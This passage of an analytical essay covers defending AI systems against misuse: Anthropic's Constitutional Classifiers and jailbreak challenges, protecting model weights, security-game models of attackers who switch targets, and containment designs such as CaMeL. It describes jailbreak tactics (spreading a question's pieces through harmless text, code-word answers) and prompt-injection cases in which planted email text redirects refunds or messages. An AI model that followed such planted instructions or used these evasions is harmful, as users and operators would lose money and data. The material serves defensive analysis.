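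There is now some evidence that people attempt this kind of misuse, which weakens the claim that the threat is imaginary. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the radio station WDBO. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes the same disclosure more strongly, saying that scientists used the models to develop such weapons. The blocked attempts do not show how many would have produced a working weapon, which is the number a defender most needs.

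### Why a narrow defence might be strong

Anthropic had a further reason for putting these weapons ahead of other dangerous uses. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company argued in an earlier version of its policy that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. Hacking skills are different because defenders can use them to find and repair flaws.

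The length of the task may also help the defender. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a filter let through half of all harmful questions, and its decisions were independent, an attacker would have a 0.4% chance of getting answers to eight questions in a row.

A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because one method works on nearly every question in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate on stopping universal jailbreaks. They argue that non-experts cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that reliably produces accurate, detailed answers.

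A narrow filter should also annoy few people, since most users never ask about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic can vet the researchers who do and exempt them from the filter. It also expects fewer people to look for ways around a filter that blocks little of what they want.

Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That is reassuring if an attacker needs advice throughout a long project, but much less so if the attacker can wait for a day when a jailbreak is available, ask dozens of questions and work from the answers. Anthropic acknowledges this second possibility but considers it less likely.

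### What the ASL-3 safeguards cover

Anthropic required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make CBRN weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had this ability, because it could not rule the ability out and wanted to start improving the safeguards before they became essential.

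The central safeguard is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check what the user asks and what Claude writes, and can stop an answer partway through. To train them, developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate examples of each. Software then translates, rewords and disguises the examples. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

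The classifiers covered less than the ASL-3 standard did. At launch they dealt only with biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering adding other CBRN threats. They were not meant to block single facts easily found elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also accepts that it has less protection against attackers who need only a little guidance or who choose an unexpected kind of weapon. The classifiers do not address ordinary crime either. If the shop built its assistant on Claude Opus 4, they would not stop the outside fraudster from redirecting a refund.

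Anthropic expected some attacks to get past the classifiers, so it added slower, more powerful monitoring, paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hired companies to watch forums and black markets. It can then retrain the classifiers on variations of a new attack. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless questions that the classifiers wrongly blocked in an advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even if a narrow filter blocks few harmless questions overall, it can be a serious nuisance to the few people who work in the subject it covers.

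### How testers attacked the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These are good results, but only the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

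A later public challenge did produce universal jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that four of them did so on all eight. Those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each. The drop from 339 to four suggests that a method that works on one question often fails on the next, though some people may have given up. Anthropic cautions that its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to defeat.

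Before launch, the company ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to deploy. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public biology sets, but those sets leave out the most dangerous material, so a low figure there is not necessarily a failure.

### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

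*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier could not understand from the answer alone. To address both, the researchers used an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

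This improved protection but took more compute, so they added a lighter first check that passes only about 10% of traffic to the heavier one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that uses signals the main model already computes while writing its answer.

The table counts a vulnerability as "high-risk" if it produced harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

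| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost compared with the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19% |
| Two-stage system with probes | more than 1,700 hours of testing | not given here | lowest of the four | about 2.5% |

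The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in protection. If the first two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. The shop can accept blocking 2% of legitimate requests, which is forty times as much, so a filter this narrow would leave almost all of that allowance for other defences. In this respect, the result supports the third argument for defending against the worst harms first.

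Even a successful jailbreak may give attackers less accurate answers. In tests of two attacks of the kind that defeated the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

Human testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but the human effort needed to break a system is becoming a poor measure of its safety. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the reward programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers.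 The tool took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic can use it to find weaknesses first, but an attacker with a similar tool would not need the 50 hours of skilled work that made the earlier results reassuring.

### Failures outside the classifiers

A strong classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic disclosed this in 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access.

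The public evidence does not show that any of these people sought help with a weapon. But for eleven months, an attacker might have found it easier to get a job rating answers than to spend 50 hours on a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues had found a smaller fault of the same kind during their tests, when a software error let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Improving the classifier further would have fixed neither fault, so a team that defends first against one terrible harm needs to check every route to the model.

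### Should protecting the weights come first?

An attacker who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would bypass the classifiers. They could run the model on their own computers, with no monitoring and no limit on the number of questions.

Stealing a model's weights is much harder than typing a question into a chatbot, so misuse through the product is probably more likely. But Anthropic can repair a classifier within days of finding a jailbreak, whereas it cannot recall stolen weights. Anyone who prioritizes irreversible harms therefore has a strong reason to rank theft highly. Securing the weights also protects against every kind of misuse a stolen model would allow, not only weapons development.

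ASL-3 includes both kinds of protection. Anthropic lists more than 100 new security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take 23 days, which would give staff time to notice.

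Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not aim to stop the most capable thieves, such as state hackers who specifically target the company, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. It excludes the strongest groups because it expects the model to add little to their ability to do harm. That reasoning covers what a state might do with the model itself, but not the weights leaking from the state to a terrorist group. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a stolen model would become widely available, partly because it expects to find out and act.

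### How developers' frameworks rank threats

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer ranks threats by choosing which dangers trigger extra safeguards. The table summarises version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest version Anthropic listed as of early December.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
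|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make jailbreaks hard to sustain and prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new ones | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses | Withstand well-funded teams, with security at about RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Publish assessments of the systems, their monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that such sabotage will not happen |
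| Automating or greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Develop stronger security and monitor all internal AI development | Withstand attackers backed by leading states, and malicious employees |

RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. The policy does not rank theft below misuse. For the two weapons dangers and for automated research, it recommends that developers show neither use of the product nor theft would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The required strength of the protections rises with the danger. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have their own threshold.

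Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

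The difference between plans and recommendations already matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a 10 November filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. The policy recommends some of the strongest protection of weights for this danger, but the column listing the company's own plans commits it to research on stronger security, not to reaching level 4.

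Anthropic faced the same choice between extreme and ordinary threats in its security work. In May 2026, it delayed a project on exceptionally secure computing environments and moved the staff to a long list of routine improvements, because it judged these would do more for safety. By October, it had built prototypes of the secure environments and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

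Other developers also choose their priorities mainly by category. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025 and found that they tended to concentrate on a fixed list of dangers, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A fixed list covers only the disasters its writers thought of, which is a particular weakness in a policy meant to prevent harms that nobody can learn from afterwards.

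All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. When a company does not publish the likelihood and severity estimates behind its choices, outsiders cannot tell whether it has put the right threats first. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

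Anthropic's score also applies to a policy it has since replaced. The February 2026 rewrite introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic says "quantify risk" across its deployed models. These could answer part of the criticism about undefined risk. But in the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had warned that judging risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

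### Two lists of priorities for the whole field

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts what governments, companies and researchers should work on first. They chose the areas in four steps:

1. Interview senior experts in AI, cybersecurity and policy.
2. Hold a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined the proposals and scored their importance.
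3. Ask seven more experts how difficult each proposal would be to carry out.
4. Calculate cost-effectiveness from an area's importance, the effort it needs and how much work others are already doing on it.

This produced one list of the ten most important areas and another of the ten most cost-effective. The table gives the top five of each.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
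| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states | A shared collection of security guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for expert attack testing |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access and do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects weights and data while in use | A risk framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on |

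Only two areas appear in both top tens: sharing information and the risk framework for agents. Three of the ten most important areas concern protecting weights, namely the first and fourth entries above and a tamper-proof hardware module in eighth place. None of the three is among the ten most cost-effective. As with the shop's login and photograph checker, spending the next dollar on the most serious threat does not always achieve the most. Neither list has an area specifically about jailbreaks, the attack that ASL-3 focuses on.

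Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells attack testing and security assessments to AI developers. Its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and specifications for attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured the company. There were also few participants, so inviting a few different people to the workshop could have changed which areas reached either list.

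## Attackers who switch to what is left undefended

A ranking based on past attacks is useful only while attackers keep doing what they did before. Once a defender acts on the ranking, the lowest-ranked attacks get the least protection, and an attacker who knows this can switch to them. Some rankings, such as OWASP's, are public, and attackers can work out a private one by sending test messages and noting which fail.

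### One reviewer and two attacks

Suppose the online shop hires a reviewer who always recognises an attack. The reviewer has time to check all the refund requests, all the requests for customer data, or a random share of each. If the reviewer checks a share x of the data requests and 1 − x of the refund requests, data theft succeeds with probability 1 − x and refund fraud with probability x.

In the figures used earlier to rank these threats, each successful data theft costs $100, each successful refund fraud costs $40, and 90% of attempts are refund fraud. If that mix continues, the average loss per attempt in dollars is:

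loss = 0.1 × 100(1 − x) + 0.9 × 40x = 10 + 26x

The loss is lowest when the reviewer checks only refunds (x = 0). The shop then loses $10 per attempt, all of it through data theft, which always succeeds. If every attacker notices and switches to data theft, the loss rises to $100 per attempt.

The shop can limit this risk by making the two attacks equally costly:

100(1 − x) = 40x, so x = 0.71

The loss is then $28.60 per attempt whichever attack people choose. Any other split makes one of the attacks more costly, so this one has the lowest worst case. (The worst-case risk for altered images rests on the same idea, that the attacker will use whatever works.)

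| Share of data requests checked | Past mix continues | Everyone tries data theft | Everyone tries refund fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $100.00 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $23.00 | $50.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.71 | $28.60 | $28.60 | $28.60 |
| 1 | $36.00 | $0 | $40.00 |

If attackers never switch, this guarantee costs the shop $18.60 more per attempt than checking only refunds, which makes its total loss almost three times the minimum. If they all switch, the guarantee saves $71.40 per attempt. It is the less expensive choice once data theft makes up more than about 29% of attempts.

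### Security games

The shop's problem is a small security game, in which a defender commits to a plan for using limited resources and an attacker sees the plan before choosing a target. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys these models and their uses. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model since 2007 to randomise its road checkpoints, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used another since 2009 to schedule its officers.

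Randomness lets a defender protect more targets than it has guards. In one of the survey's examples, two guards protect four targets, and the best plan is to guard them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. An attacker gains 10 from the fourth target if it is unguarded and loses 5 if it is guarded, so the average gain from attacking it is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. The average gain from each of the other three targets is also zero. An attacker who knows all these probabilities still doesn't know where the guards are on a given day.

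The defender still cares which target the attacker picks, because the defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on the first and 4.7 from an attack on the fourth. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is best for the defender. Sinha and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because a tiny change in the plan can usually make the attacker prefer that target. In this example, the defender could make the first target the attacker's best choice by guarding it slightly less often and the others slightly more.

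According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual reason for having the defender move first is that a defender must act every day, while an attacker can watch for a while before acting. That fits a fraudster who can email the shop for weeks, but other attackers may see little or nothing of the defence. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves, however, that under a condition on how the defender can deploy its resources, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium plan against one who cannot. In the shop's case, x = 0.71 gives the same guarantee whether or not the attacker can watch.

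### When a target is too secure

The guarantee assumes that attackers might choose whichever attack costs the shop most. Most fraudsters want money, though, and the attack that pays them best may not be that one. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) modelled a defender who does not know how much an attacker values each target. She found that a target can be too secure, because protecting it pushes attackers towards something the defender values more.

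Suppose a stolen customer record sells for $10 but costs the shop $100, while a false refund earns the fraudster $40 and costs the shop the same amount. The shop stops 90% of refund frauds but can stop only 20% of data thefts. The fraudster earns an average of $4 per attempt at refund fraud and $8 per attempt at data theft, so he steals data, and the shop loses an average of $80 per attempt. If the shop stopped only 79% of refund frauds, the fraudster would earn an average of $8.40 per attempt at refund fraud. He would switch back to it, and the shop would lose $8.40 per attempt instead of $80.

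Few shops should try this. If records sold for $11 instead of $10, the fraudster would keep stealing data even after the shop weakened its refund checks. Easier refunds might also attract new fraudsters. But the example shows why a fall in refund fraud is not always good news. Bier observes that occasional small attacks can indicate that a defence is working.

It can also be right to leave something undefended. Suppose attackers could also steal gift-card codes, at a cost of $100 per theft. To minimise the worst case, the reviewer should check half of the data requests, half of the gift-card requests and no refunds. Either kind of theft would then cost an average of $50 per attempt, while refund fraud would cost only $40 even though it always succeeded. Adding more serious threats weakens the guarantee further. With one reviewer spread evenly over ten attacks that cost $100 each, the average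 loss would be $90 per attempt. Bier similarly concludes that a defender with a growing number of targets can reduce successful attacks at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is limited.

In Bier's model, it is better for a single decision-maker to set the defences for all targets than for each target to have its own. If the shop's refunds team and privacy team set their own defences, each would benefit from driving attackers towards the other.

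More surprisingly, the defender in her model prefers attackers to know how it has divided its resources. Revealing a ranking can still be dangerous, but her defender has already allowed for how attackers will react. A shop that checks only refunds could lose $100 per attempt if attackers found out, while one that has chosen x = 0.71 loses $28.60 whether they know or not. The result applies to revealing how much protection each target has. Publishing a filter's exact rules could still help an attacker get past it.

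### Attackers who do not all adapt

The shop's attackers have different aims and skills. A dishonest customer who wants money back for a lamp probably has no buyer for stolen addresses. A snoop who wants to know about one person's purchase has no use for a refund. If a share q of attackers switch to whatever costs the shop most, and the rest keep to the past mix, the average loss is:

loss = (1 − q)(10 + 26x) + q × max[100(1 − x), 40x]

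The shop should check only refunds (x = 0) when q is below about 21%, and choose x = 0.71 when q is higher. Checking only refunds costs $19 per attempt if 10% of attackers switch and $55 if half do, compared with $28.60 for the guarantee. The shop therefore only needs to judge whether more than about a fifth of its attackers would switch, not estimate q precisely. The jump from 0 to 0.71 comes from the assumption that success falls in a straight line as protection rises. If each extra hour of checking achieved less than the one before, the best split would change gradually as q rose.

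Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, built a model of this kind for defence against terrorism, because most earlier models had assumed that every attacker was strategic. Other researchers allow for attackers who respond to a defence imperfectly. In one version that Sinha and colleagues describe, the probability of an attack on target t is proportional to:

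e^(w_t c_t + a_t)

Here c_t is the chance that the target is protected, a_t is its attractiveness, and w_t is a negative number estimated from data. More protection makes an attack less likely but never impossible. Models like this suit wildlife protection, where researchers cannot expect poachers to be completely strategic.

The shop may also be wrong about its losses. If each data theft really costs $400, the split that equalises the losses from the two attacks is x = 0.91, and the loss is $36.40 per attempt. A shop that planned for $100 would have chosen 0.71 and could lose $114 per attempt. If it planned for $400 and the true cost was $100, it would lose at most $36.40, which is $7.80 more than necessary. When it is this unsure, the shop should lean towards the higher estimate.

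### Weakest-link models

Switching also takes effort. A refund fraudster who turns to data theft must learn which messages extract records and then find a buyer for them. In weakest-link models from security economics, attackers therefore use the cheapest route still open, and only if it is profitable. The defender only has to close the profitable routes.

In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) asked what a defender should do without knowing which attacks are cheapest to carry out. In their example there are 25 possible attacks, each with its own defence, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows the cost of carrying out each attack. The table compares a defender who must buy all its defences at the start with one who can add defences after seeing which attacks occur.

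| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Level 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| Level 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Level 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With a little uncertainty, a defender that can choose its defences only once buys an extra one in case it has misjudged the order of attacks. With a lot of uncertainty, it buys none, because it is too likely to protect the wrong things. A defender that can respond later starts with fewer defences and adds more as attacks reveal the weak points. At uncertainty level 1, this approach allows more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%.

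Böhme and Moore conclude that a breach may be a side effect of a sensible strategy instead of a sign of negligence. But waiting for an attack before fixing a weakness only works if the defender notices the attack and can absorb the losses. Refund fraud appears in the shop's accounts, but a thief who copies addresses may leave no trace, so nobody would know to fix the weakness. Waiting is also unsuitable for misuse that could do permanent harm. Böhme and Moore point out that their model leaves out harm to the public.

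Attackers can also move from one organisation to another. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* compares several ways defenders' security can depend on one another. In a "weakest link" setting, the least protected participant determines everyone's security. In a "weakest target" setting, the attacker hits only the least protected participant, so a shop may be safe if it is slightly harder to rob than its competitors. Being a harder target saves the shop money but may not reduce fraud overall.

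Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 organisations facing 50 ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. Requiring every organisation to spend at least 2% of its resources on security led to lower losses than letting each choose the spending that was best for itself. The researchers take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link problem, in which coordination matters more than better individual decisions. The result depends partly on the assumed relationship between spending and protection, in which spending 1% stops 28% of attacks and spending 2% stops about 52%. The researchers fitted this curve to average figures for real organisations but chose its shape themselves.

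### How often attackers switch in practice

When UK banks began requiring a PIN instead of a signature for card payments, fraud in shops fell. Böhme and Moore report that fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases, such as those made online, then rose steeply. The banks had correctly predicted that losses from lost and stolen cards would fall, but they had not predicted how quickly criminals would change tactics.

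The United States had no such surge when it began moving to chip cards in 2015. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, examined debit-card payments over the networks that also carry credit cards. Remote fraud had already risen from 0.143% of the value of remote payments in 2013 to 0.169% in 2015. Over the next two years it rose by less than 0.02 percentage points. Hayashi suggests that criminals could still commit fraud in shops, because cards kept their magnetic stripes and many purchases needed no PIN, and that online sellers and banks had already adopted fairly advanced protection. As the first reason suggests, attackers have no need to switch if the old route still works, so a lack of switching does not prove success.

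In Mexico, Ford fitted some new cars in four states with Lojack, a hidden radio tracker that helps police recover stolen vehicles. Local advertising publicised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by about 22 a year, so displacement offset 18% of the reduction. He found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, which suggests that many wanted parts for particular cars.

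Ayres and Levitt studied the same device in the United States, where thieves could not tell which cars had it. Their paper, *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reports a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. Owners without a tracker benefited too, because any car might have had one. This is consistent with Bier's preference for visible defences, since thieves could know that trackers were common without knowing which cars had them. The shop could likewise announce that it checks a large share of data requests at random, without revealing which ones.

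The evidence from airports is harder to interpret. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review of five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening introduced in the 1970s. Hijackings fell by about six per period, but other terrorist incidents, such as bombings and hostage-taking, rose by nearly seven. The combined change was not statistically significant. These counts cannot show whether total harm rose or fell, because a bombing and a hijacking may kill very different numbers of people. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived, and found that some kinds of attack increased and others decreased.

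Online criminals can replace a lost tool quickly. In December 2022, police seized the websites of 48 services that sold denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the services returned, typically within a day, although they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks, and some of that fall may have been the usual Christmas lull. Another 13 seizures the following May had no clear effect on attack numbers. The campaign persuaded some operators to quit, since 23 of the 48 services never came back, but new services opened and customers may have found other methods. The campaign would have looked far more successful if judged by the number of services closed rather than the number of attacks.

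Attackers often do not switch. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, and found displacement in only 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime that the measures had not targeted also fell. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

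Those averages probably understate how readily the shop's fraudster would switch. A burglar who moves to another town has to travel and learn the area, while a fraudster may only need to write a different email. Evaluators can also miss displacement if they don't look for other crimes and methods. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* describes a study in which better home security was followed by more robbery and more theft of vehicles and bicycles. It also reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened security, cocaine traffickers used port employees to get past the checks. The shop should therefore record attempts of every kind, including misuse of staff accounts, before and after it adds a defence.

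### Comparing defences by their published scores

An attacker can also adapt without changing targets, by rewriting the same attack until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that most of the defences it examined failed against attackers who adapted to them, though many of these defences had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks.

A published attack success rate may therefore reveal more about the test than about the defence. Suppose filter A lets through 2% of a public collection of injections and filter B lets through 10%. Against someone who spends a day adapting to each filter, A lets through 90% and B 40%. A team that compared published scores would choose A. If a share q of real attackers adapt, the two success rates are:

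filter A: 2% + 88% × q

filter B: 10% + 30% × q

Filter B is better once more than about 14% of attackers adapt. Scores on fixed attacks still have some use, because many attackers copy what they find online, and a filter that fails on well-known attacks is unlikely to stop new ones. But a small difference between two low scores is a poor reason to prefer one defence over the other, especially if the researchers used different attacks or gave their attackers different amounts of time.

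A fairer comparison would give the same testers the same time and money to attack each defence and let them adapt to it. For the shop, the testers should try to get an undeserved refund by any method, so that the result also counts those who switch from hidden instructions to doctored photographs.

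## Limiting the damage instead of stopping each attack

Because attackers can adapt to almost any filter, some security specialists advise developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model. They recommend containment, which means restricting what a system can reach or do so that a successful attack causes little harm. At the online shop, a filter tries to keep hidden instructions in the fraudster's email from influencing the assistant. With containment, the shop sends refunds only to the card used for the purchase, so the fraudster gains nothing even if the assistant follows the instructions.

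*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes defending against injection, where a developer asks what can reach the agent, from containment, where the developer asks what the agent can reach afterwards. A team that could contain every attack would not need to rank them.

### OWASP's advice and least privilege

In the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP recommends containment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will get past the model's boundary between instructions and data, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. An agent should have as few tools as possible, each with few functions and permissions. SC Media reports a related warning that developers should expect outsiders to discover hidden prompts and should never rely on those prompts alone to enforce a rule. For example, a line in an assistant's prompt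 that forbids refunds above $50 is a weak control, so the refund system itself has to refuse them.

Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is more specific. According to Constantin's summary, he recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint between the model and other software, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. OpenAI tells companies that their access controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Containment can therefore limit the harm from errors as well as attacks.

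Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its task requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do), limited which functions the agent could call. Attacks succeeded 46–49% of the time without this restriction and 6–7% of the time with it, although the model was given the same list of functions in both cases.

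Least privilege cannot block an attack that uses a function the task needs. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the system email out private data. Stopping this requires controlling which data goes into each action.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, provides this control. It builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request but never the contents of emails or web pages. A second, quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, as in "show the user summary 1", without reading them.

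In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. Text hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, but it can trick the quarantined model into giving the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan then runs as written and sends the reminder to the attacker.

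CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from the email, so it counts as untrusted too.
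4. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the action. If the address is not on a trusted list, the system can ask the user.

A cautious policy for sending a message m to a recipient r could be:

allow only if r ∈ readers(m) and sources(r) ⊆ trusted

The first condition requires that r be allowed to read everything that went into m. If m combines a file that Alice and Bob may read with one that Bob and Carol may read, only Bob may receive m. The second condition requires that r's address come entirely from trusted sources.

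Untrusted data can still affect which of the planner's branches the program follows, but it cannot add new branches, however persuasive the text. This is stronger protection than a filter offers. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of injections a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that each policy judges a single action as it happens, so it cannot naturally express a requirement about the whole task, such as that every open complaint must end in a reply. The paper's extension checks the entire plan before it runs. If the plan could break a rule, the checker produces an example of how, which the planner can use to fix the plan.

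### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a figure from an early version. They blame many of the failures on policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. Later tests by other researchers found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted copy of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers' own design completed 59, though they had more reason to tune it than the CaMeL copy.

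CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because of its policies. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova ran it with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. It completed 13 to 17 with the policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. But leaving them off is risky. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model when CaMeL ran without policies, and none succeeded with them on.

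The rest of the performance loss comes from planning before the agent has seen any data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, even with the policies turned off. Most of the lost tasks needed a step that became obvious only after the agent had seen some data, when the plan was already fixed. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may reduce this loss.

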